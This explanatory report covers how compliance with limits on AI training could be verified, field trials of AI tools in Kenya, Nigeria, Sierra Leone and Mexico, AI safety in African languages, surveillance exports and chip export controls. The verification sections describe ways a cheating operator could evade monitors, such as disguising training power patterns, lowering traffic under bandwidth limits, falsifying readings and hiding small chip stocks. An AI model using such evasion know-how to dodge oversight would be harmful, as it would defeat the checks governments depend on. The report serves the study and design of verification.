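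A power meter on a whole building would be less intrusive. When thousands of chips train a model together, they pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. The best disguise, varying the amount of work between pauses, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small trials, training with this disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much computation.

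These results make power meters look promising, but they come from a model of a data centre. The meter also detects only the rhythm of power use, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off. Kimpson and colleagues set their day-long test to a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. If 500 large data centres were monitored, that would mean a false alarm every two days on average, so governments would need a quick way to investigate alarms before anyone called them violations.

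Instead of detecting training, a verifier could make it impractical by limiting how fast servers can exchange data. Copies of a model that answer questions have little to tell each other, but copies in training must constantly combine what they have learned. On two servers with four chips in all, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured about 100,000 times as much traffic in training as in answering questions. They found that a limit of one megabyte a second between servers allowed the test model to answer queries but prevented training from finishing in a reasonable time. The limit would be even more restrictive for a large model. Each full exchange for one the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, involves about 1.34 terabytes, so

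time for one exchange = 1.34 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or about 15 days

and ordinary training needs many thousands of exchanges. A cheat can train with far fewer. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried a method in which servers work alone for 500 steps between exchanges, traffic fell about a hundredfold. Their limit withstood that attempt, though better methods could defeat it. The prototype also relied on monitoring software on the operator's own servers, where a determined cheat might falsify the readings, and merely loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit.

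Any device that watches a rival's data centre raises the question of who built it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one that neither side would have to take on trust. It would compute a short fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves the building and send only the fingerprints to the verifier. Each side could watch the device's signals through passive optical splitters. The verifier could later pick fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, then

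chance of exposure with 3,200 checks = 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

The team has published only a design, and expects a demonstration device to take a few engineers several months to build. The device would also need guards and cameras around the building, because without them someone could carry the results of a secret job out on a disk.

Larger trials have started. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the hardware firm's own pilot, which taps the network of a rack of H200 chips and reruns some of the chips' computations elsewhere. It also describes a testbed run by Lucid Computing, a startup, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including negative ones. The team's attempts are the most valuable tests so far, because people trying to defeat a check will look for weaknesses that its designers missed.

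Even without a treaty, developers may start to prove which version of a model is running. Participants in *AViD Workshop 2026* thought this feasible with current methods, and developers have a commercial reason to do it because it would help them detect tampering. A health ministry could then confirm that the AI assistant in its clinics is still the one its doctors tested.

### How far a hidden stock of chips would go

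All of these devices monitor data centres the verifier knows about, so a government that wanted to cheat might train a model somewhere else. How many chips it would have to hide depends on the size of the training run and how long it is willing to wait.

Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of the top speed of an Nvidia H100 at the usual precision. With 100,000 chips,

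time = 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

With a tenth as many chips, the run takes ten times as long. The table also shows what happens if the computation needed for an equally capable model falls each year to a third of the previous year's level, the estimate Scher and colleagues cite in their draft superintelligence agreement. The power figures scale down from Scher and Thiergart's 130 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 H100s.

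| Hidden chips | Power | Time with today's methods | With methods two years from now | With methods four years from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 29 days | 3 days | 9 hours |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 290 days | 32 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 8 years | 11 months | 5 weeks |

With today's methods, a violator who wants to move quickly needs a site that is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can usually find an unconcealed site of about 10,000 H100s, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In a trial they cite, a program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 chips or more.

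Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would escape most satellite searches, and together they could finish the run in about 290 days if the links between them added no time. In practice the links would slow the run, but the training methods that weaken Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit would also reduce the delay.

Better algorithms most help a violator who is willing to wait. Someone with 1,000 chips who started today would need eight years to produce the model. If they waited two years and used the methods available then, they would have it less than three years from now. A fixed stock of chips therefore becomes more useful every year, at least until the chips wear out.

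A hidden model that arrives three years late may hardly matter if the agreement was meant to stop either side from gaining a military lead and both have advanced by then. But if the agreement was meant to keep everyone below a level of AI ability that threatens human survival, the delay only postpones the disaster.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The draft agreement uses the lowest limit, which is the easiest to break in secret because a thousand chips can perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. A low limit gives more protection against better algorithms, but inspectors have to find much smaller sites.

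Counting chips may work better than looking for buildings. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through the factories of one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and only three firms make the fast memory they need, so governments could track new chips from the start. Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which researchers could trace to their owners. Smaller companies that investigators could identify probably own much of the rest. Perhaps a million chips have no known owner, and about 7,900 would be enough for a year-long training run of 10²⁶ operations.

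### What would show that checking works

The objection that nobody can check compliance can be tested directly for known data centres. A team of skilled engineers could try to hide training on a working cluster of several thousand chips, at times known only to a referee, while verifiers used the proposed devices to detect it. If the verifiers caught all of 60 attempts and raised few false alarms, they could be about 95 per cent confident that such a team would get away with fewer than one attempt in 20. If the engineers often succeeded, the critics would be right, at least about those devices. American and Chinese teams could take turns at hiding and checking, using older chips and an open-weight model so that neither side revealed much. This would be an AI version of the 1988 experiment, and Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperation in this area relatively safe.

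No such trial could settle whether hidden sites exist. The decisive evidence would be a census comparing manufacturers' sales records with the chips inspectors found. To rule out a year-long run of 10²⁶ operations, the census would have to account for all but 7,900 of 20.2 million chips, or 99.96 per cent. After two more years of better algorithms, it could miss only about 900. Present records fall far short of that standard, so the critics are still right about small hidden stocks, although a project with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal.

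## What deployed AI has done in poorer countries

Nurses, teachers and shopkeepers in poorer countries already use AI, often with a donor's help. Field trials show that AI can raise test scores, ease distress and improve medical notes. They have not shown that patients recover more often, and in one trial AI advice seems to have left the weakest businesses worse off.

### Clinics in Nairobi and Kano

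The closest real equivalent of the clinics' AI assistant is AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. AI Consult runs on an OpenAI model and checks the notes as the clinician types them. A green mark means it found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice. A red alert warns of a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

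In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. When an OpenAI model rated the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22 per cent. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. According to iAfrica, two patients died during the study, and reviewers thought both deaths might have been prevented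 if clinicians had followed the tool's alerts.

A second study at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an almost identical version of the tool. The study enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures over the next 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an emergency referral or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other.

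The raw figures slightly favour working without AI, but the two groups of officers saw patients at different mixes of clinics. After adjusting for this, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. A small benefit might still be worth buying, because the model cost about four cents per patient. If the estimate of five is right,

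model cost per failure prevented = (1,000 × $0.04) ÷ 5 = $8

before counting the software around the model and the staff who maintain it.

The notes improved in this trial too. A study in Kano, in northern Nigeria, suggests why better notes may not mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers drew up a care plan for each patient, read an AI model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 visits, and the doctors' ratings came from the 491 in which the plans appeared in random order.

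The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients. Academic doctors who saw only the written records preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results. The AI led workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to order needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections. Neither a reviewer nor an AI model can tell from the written record alone what the health worker failed to ask or notice. Penda's fall in errors was also measured from written notes, so it may overstate the gain to patients.

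### A maths tutor in Sierra Leone

AI has had a clearer benefit in schools. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 government-supported secondary schools in Port Loko District. The researchers randomly chose half of the 48 maths classes to use the tutoring mode of Google's Gemini, which mostly asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. For eight weeks in late 2025, their teachers built two of the four weekly lessons around it, with two students sharing each tablet or computer.

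Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Gemini classes than in the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, a figure that is large partly because many students there learn little in a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or almost twice the estimate.

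Stronger students gained most. For each standard deviation by which a student started above the average, the effect grew by about 0.195, which implies

one standard deviation above average: 0.258 + 0.195 ≈ 0.45

one standard deviation below average: 0.258 − 0.195 ≈ 0.06

This result gives a ministry that wants to raise its average score much more reason to fund the program than one that wants to help students who have fallen behind. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so some of the gain may come from the devices, the work in pairs, or the monitor at each school who kept the tablets charged. Students took the final test as the trial ended, so nobody yet knows how much they will remember a year later.

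### Advice on business and mental health

AI advice can also help some people and hurt others. In 2023, researchers gave half of 640 small business owners in Kenya a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the rest a standard business guide. Four in five of the owners had never used generative AI, according to the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The journal article on the trial, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But the adviser made businesses that were already weak do almost 10 per cent worse, and it may have made strong ones do over 15 per cent better.

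If a donor offered the adviser to equal numbers of weak and strong businesses and these estimates held, the average gain would be about 2.5 per cent, even though the programme would leave half the clients poorer. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which suggestions they put into practice.

The most encouraging health result comes from Mexico. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) offered half of 1,964 women with psychological distress free access to Mindsurf, a commercial app whose AI agent uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Over six months, the mental health of the women offered the app improved by 0.29 standard deviations relative to the rest, within the range found in studies of psychotherapy, and severe symptoms became less common. These women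 were also 35 per cent more likely to see a therapist, which is evidence against the fear that an app will replace skilled care.

Fewer than one in ten women still used the app after six months, and average use totalled only about four hours, yet the benefit lasted. A donor judging the project by active users would have wrongly called it a failure. However, the women reported their own symptoms and knew whether they had the app, so hope may account for part of the improvement. Mindsurf also restricts its agent to mental health, has professionals review some conversations and screens for signs of acute distress. The result is therefore weak evidence about general chatbots without these protections.

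### Why a person in the loop may not be enough

Donors often rely on a nurse or teacher to catch the AI's mistakes. In Kano, the AI model made almost four recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but Abaluck and colleagues found that they were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

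In Nairobi, by contrast, clinicians often did not follow sound advice. Agweyu and colleagues asked a panel of family doctors to review 1,000 red alerts. The panel judged 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the alerts, and the panel thought the clinicians' decision on whether to follow the advice was justified in 28 per cent of cases.

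A contract that requires a nurse to approve every dose is still sensible, but she may not reject the wrong ones, so funders need to test the nurse and the assistant together. The trials used models that are now at least a year old. Newer ones would probably have given the Kano health workers better advice, but a better model would solve only part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the symptoms the doctors had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

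### Who paid and who took part

| Study | Main result | Funding and the supplier's role |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, maths tutor | Scores up 0.26 standard deviations | Google.org and the Gates Foundation paid; Google helped run the trial; an outside firm set and scored the tests |
| Nairobi, 2025 | Fewer errors in clinical notes | Staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study |
| Nairobi, 2026 | No significant change in treatment failure | The Gates Foundation paid; OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no role in the trial |
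| Kano | Better notes, little or no improvement seen by doctors on site | The Gates Foundation and the World Bank paid; one researcher works for the clinics' operator |
| Kenya, business adviser | No clear average effect; weak firms did worse | Universities and charitable funds paid; OpenAI is not among the listed funders |
| Mexico, mental health app | Mental health up 0.29 standard deviations | The Agency Fund, a charitable funder, paid; the researchers declare no financial ties |

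The Mexican trial was independent and found a large benefit, so supplier involvement does not by itself explain the good results. Google guarded against the most obvious bias in its trial by having the tests scored by a firm that did not know which students had used Gemini. However, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments, the data are not available to the public, even on request, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Agweyu and colleagues have promised to deposit anonymised data from the Nairobi trial within a year of publication.

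More results are coming. The AEA RCT Registry's *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a trial of Farmer.Chat, an advisory chatbot, that will track yields and incomes in 600 Kenyan villages over two growing seasons. Another trial will test the chatbot in 317 Ethiopian communities, according to the registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*. Fab AI has registered trials of Gemini's tutoring mode in India, in maths (2025) and science (2026). J-PAL's *March 2026 Global Monthly Newsletter* (2026) announced a fund from the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation to evaluate health AI, starting with tools like Penda's.

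AI advice is already used far more widely than it has been tested. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that Farmer.Chat, a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green, has reached 460,000 farmers and advisers in five countries. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* cites a 2025 survey in which 70 per cent of farmers had applied the chatbot's recommendations within 30 days. This shows that farmers trust the advice, but not that it improves their harvests. The Kenyan business owners also acted on AI advice, and some did worse as a result.

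### Safety in African languages

All these averages depend on the language people use. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmful and harmless requests in ten African languages and in English. Native speakers checked the local situations in the requests and corrected the translations. A safe model should refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the models, averaged across the ten languages.

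| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open-weight) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B (Alibaba, open-weight) | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, open-weight) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

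The best closed model is almost as safe in African languages as in English, but the small open-weight models lose more than half their safety score. A donor may prefer a small model because it is cheap and runs without a good internet connection. Patients who write in Hausa or Twi would then get the least safe version of an assistant that looked acceptable in an English demonstration.

The scores come from another OpenAI model, which may favour OpenAI's style. Automated judges also made many mistakes in African languages in the AI institutes' joint tests. Azime and colleagues had people check a sample, but a gap of two or three points between models would still mean little. Flaws in the judge are much less likely to explain the gaps of over 40 points between English and African languages.

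A model's poor command of a language can also be mistaken for caution. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests because their answers were garbled or incomplete, not because they had recognised any danger. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would make such a model look safe. The same model would also fail to help a mother asking about a fever. If its Wolof improved without further safety training, it might start giving usable answers to harmful requests.

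In *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, models refused about 90 per cent of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55 per cent of the same requests in four languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. In *AfriGuard*, Azime and colleagues tested specialised filters, which screen requests before they reach a model. Nearly half scored 53 out of 100 or less at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, about what guessing would achieve. But the team also trained a filter on African examples, and it competed with one more than 30 times its size. Google.org and the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets in poorer countries, supported the work. Funding similar projects would be an inexpensive way for donors to make AI safer in languages that the large laboratories neglect.

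### Who buys AI surveillance

Researchers use contracts and records of protest to study governments that turn AI against their opponents, because trials in clinics and schools cannot detect this. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies supplied 32. Advanced democracies were more likely to use AI surveillance than closed autocracies, though often under stronger legal limits. Chinese sellers often offered soft loans with the equipment, in countries including Kenya and Uganda, so some of these systems were deployed with foreign assistance.

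The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman counted 201 deals up to 2021 in which Chinese companies exported face recognition, and 128 in which American companies did. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), they report that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such bias in purchases of American AI or of other advanced Chinese technology.

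Unrest therefore tends to prompt governments to buy the cameras. Political institutions also deteriorated around the time of these imports, but the cameras may not be the cause, because a frightened government may buy cameras and jail its critics for the same reason. There is better evidence of cause from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the same four economists, found that local governments there bought more face recognition after protests. Fine weather usually brings more people out to protest, but it did so less in places that had already invested in the technology. Since governments don't control the weather, this suggests that the technology itself helped suppress protest. It is uncertain whether it works as well for a police force with less money and fewer officers.

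Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter studied the Chinese company Huawei's technology transfers to other countries and found that digital repression increased afterwards in autocracies but not in established democracies. Their data include ordinary telecommunications equipment, so the result is not specific to AI. Governments that planned to repress may also have sought the equipment for that purpose.

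Uganda's government had a long record of harassing opponents before its police bought a $126 million camera system from Huawei, which gave them another way to repress those opponents. In November 2020, after security forces had killed dozens of people during protests over the arrest of the opposition candidate Bobi Wine, the police said they were using the cameras to track down suspects.

For a funder, this makes a request for surveillance technology soon after mass protests a particularly bad sign. The evidence is weaker on recent sales because the deal data end in 2021. The data also do not cover how governments now use general-purpose models, which let one official process thousands of messages, a task that once took many staff.

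### What a short trial cannot see

A trial can estimate an average effect over weeks or months, but rare harms need far larger numbers. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious adverse event that they attributed to AI Consult among the 4,693 patients in the AI group's main analysis. The highest rate of such harm that is still consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is about

3 ÷ 4,693 ≈ 1 in 1,560

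Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, so a harm at that rate would affect over 230 people a year. Nothing suggests the true rate is that high, but the trial cannot rule it out. Its researchers were advised that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

Dependence on AI tools takes longer to appear. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent during the first study, which suggests that clinicians were learning from the tool. Neither study tested how well clinicians worked after losing access to it. A clinician who has used an assistant for five years may have forgotten how to manage without it, and a three-month trial is too short to detect this.

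People also use AI for things its funder never planned. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, offered recipients in Rwanda a chatbot to explain its programme and help them plan their spending. *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility* reports that people soon asked about marital conflicts and why a child coughed at night. An assessment of the chatbot's business advice would not have covered health questions like this one.

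### The missing record

Settling whether supporting AI abroad does more good than harm would require tracking ordinary projects as well as those chosen for trials. The record for each project would include the funder, supplier, purpose, languages, model version and number of people served. It would compare what happened to those people with what happened to a similar group without the AI. It would also list errors, near misses and any use of the data by police or soldiers, and show whether the system was still running after the funding ended. The number served matters because ten wrong doses would be alarming among a thousand patients but might be fewer than nurses would make alone among a million.

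Nobody publishes a full record of what deployed AI has done in poorer countries. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw mainly on news reports, so they are likely to miss a wrong dose in a rural clinic unless a journalist reports it. Aid databases list projects and budgets but rarely identify the AI model or report its mistakes. The economists' registry covers only experiments. National regulators might provide some of the missing information, but Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

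About 30,000 consultations without a case would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. Penda's clinics alone handle that many consultations in a month. Someone would have to call the patients afterwards, as Agweyu and colleagues did on the third and fourteenth days, and have doctors judge whether the AI contributed to any harm.

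## Whether security conditions on exported AI hold

Suppliers and donors use security conditions to try to stop people from copying a child's medical records, for example, or sending the chips that run the clinics' assistant to a buyer in another country. A follow-up call can reveal that the child got the wrong dose, but it can't reveal either of these breaches. Security conditions help only if somebody can detect a breach and respond to it.

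### Six dangers

| Danger | Usual condition | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion: chips go to a barred buyer | An export licence that names the buyer and forbids resale | The supplier's government, through inspections, fines and prosecutions |
| Remote use: a barred company rents chips in another country | The data centre must identify its customers and obtain a licence for large ones | The supplier's government, which can refuse further chips |
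| Theft of model weights | Guards, encryption and limits on staff access | Mainly the developer and the data centre |
| Tampering with chips or software | Inspection of the hardware, and software with the maker's digital signature | The buyer's engineers, if it has any |
| Foreign access to data | Storage inside the country, with encryption keys that only the buyer holds | The buyer, through its contract and courts |
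| Withdrawal of service by the supplier's government | Advance notice and the right to keep a working copy | The buyer, through a contract that does not bind that government |

Diversion, remote use and theft of weights mainly hurt the supplier's side, and the American government has inspectors and prosecutors to pursue them. Tampering, foreign access to data and withdrawal of service hurt the recipient, who usually has only a contract. A court can make a company pay damages for breaking that contract, but a ministry in Lusaka or Jakarta can't use it to block an order from the American government.

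### From the Diffusion Rule to the Gulf

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes as an expansion of controls on both chips and model weights. The rule would have let close allies buy chips almost freely and limited most other countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s each over three years, with more available to buyers who won special authorisation. Authorised data centres would have had to meet baseline security requirements, some starting only in January 2026, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody learned whether the security requirements would have worked.

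The administration negotiated with individual buyers instead. That same week, Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where the two governments announced an AI campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. American companies were to run its data centres, and the United Arab Emirates promised to prevent diversion and bring its security rules closer to American ones. G42, the Emirati company building the campus, had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department required security measures and regular reports but did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach.

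The delivery schedule may be the best safeguard in the Emirates, because G42 has good reason to keep to the security conditions while it waits for the rest of the chips. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity. G42 will have less reason to comply once it has enough chips, or once a Chinese supplier can offer good ones.

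Washington also sets conditions on chips it allows into China. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps licensed shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. Buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. The laboratory protects the United States by checking that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows, but it does not look for hidden flaws on the buyer's behalf.

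Governments can also trade a security condition away. In late 2025 the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026. The rule extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China suspended new controls on rare earths in return. American manufacturers needed the minerals, so the exchange may have been sensible, but it shows that whether a condition stays in force can depend on trade disputes unrelated to AI.

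### Smuggled chips

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. He allegedly used false paperwork and sent shipments through third countries, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Servers with eight H100s have sold for roughly $300,000 each, so $300 million would buy about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips. That is enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a year, so if prosecutors are right, one small exporter can supply a serious AI project.

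He has not stood trial, but other cases have ended in guilty pleas. In December 2025, prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had admitted to smuggling in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors also said that people in the same network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. It grew in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls* (2026). According to a timeline published by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department, Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed,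 and American agents inspected the company alongside Singaporean police. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore had begun its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases.

The criminal investigation was still open in mid-November 2026, and the American statement referred only to conduct that "may have occurred". Even if Megaspeed broke no law, the case shows how slow enforcement is. Investigators took at least four months to request the main supplier's records, and a buyer who diverts 8,000 chips can train a large model in a year.

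The same statement counts 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars of semiconductors, and says monetary penalties in export control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden years. These figures show active enforcement, but they don't show whether smuggling has declined, because more cases could result from better policing or from more smuggling. The penalties also cover all controlled exports, not only AI chips. A useful measure would compare the number of chips investigators recovered with the number smuggled, but the number smuggled is a guess. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

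Checking for missing chips is easy when an inspector can enter the building. Suppose a data centre has sold 5 per cent of its chips and an inspector looks for 60 serial numbers chosen at random. Then

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

whether the data centre bought 1,000 chips or 100,000. The inspector needs a true list of what the manufacturer shipped, and the owner must not know the numbers in advance. A condition that gave inspectors both would cost little, and an honest recipient would lose almost nothing by accepting it.

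### Rented chips

Counting chips does not reveal whether a barred company is using them over the internet. American rules long restricted chip sales to Chinese companies but covered renting much less. Guidance issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary needs a licence to obtain advanced chips (summarised in Crowell & Moring, 2026). The company could still rent them from a Malaysian or Singaporean data centre.

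The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. An operator that already has such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future chips. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos.

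The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so

threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

If each of those chips sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would take about 114 days to perform the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them over ten years. The rule therefore allows enough computing power to train a model that was good by 2024 standards, but makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented American chips.

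The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company that rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators would apparently stay below it. The company could use all 7,000 chips to run models for customers, although connecting them to train one model might make the data centres "linked" and bring them under the rule. Chinese companies may therefore find it easier to run models abroad than to train them there. An operator could also fail to notice that several small customers belong to the same Chinese parent, and the exporter's duty depends on what the exporter knows.

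The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Brazilian cloud company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Brazil without one. The exemption makes inspection easier for Washington but leaves Brazil more dependent on American operators, while another part of the Commerce Department promotes American AI exports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

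The Commerce Department will have to enforce a rule that other agencies wrote. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says he had never seen that happen before.

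After two weeks the rule has no enforcement record, but the affected companies seem to expect it to matter. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres. Moonshot would have less reason to expect such a delay if it thought it could easily evade the rule.

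### Stolen weights, hidden devices and foreign courts

The November rule also removed the export category for model weights that the Diffusion Rule had created. That category would have done little to prevent theft, because licensing only restrains exporters who follow the law. The security duties for data centres, which were not enforced, might have helped more. How well the weights are protected depends on where they are stored. If the clinics only send questions to a model in an American company's cloud, the weights stay under the company's control. If the company installs a closed model in the health ministry's data centre, the ministry gains independence, but the security of the weights then depends on the ministry's guards and passwords.

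Measures that protect the supplier can look like tampering to the buyer. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Two weeks earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having built. A location tracker does not read the buyer's data, but a buyer who finds one may reasonably wonder what else is hidden in the equipment. A digital signature proves that software came from its maker, but the maker could still have included a back door. Independent laboratories could examine samples for the buyer, as they already do for the American government, though a well-hidden flaw in a modern chip is very difficult to find.

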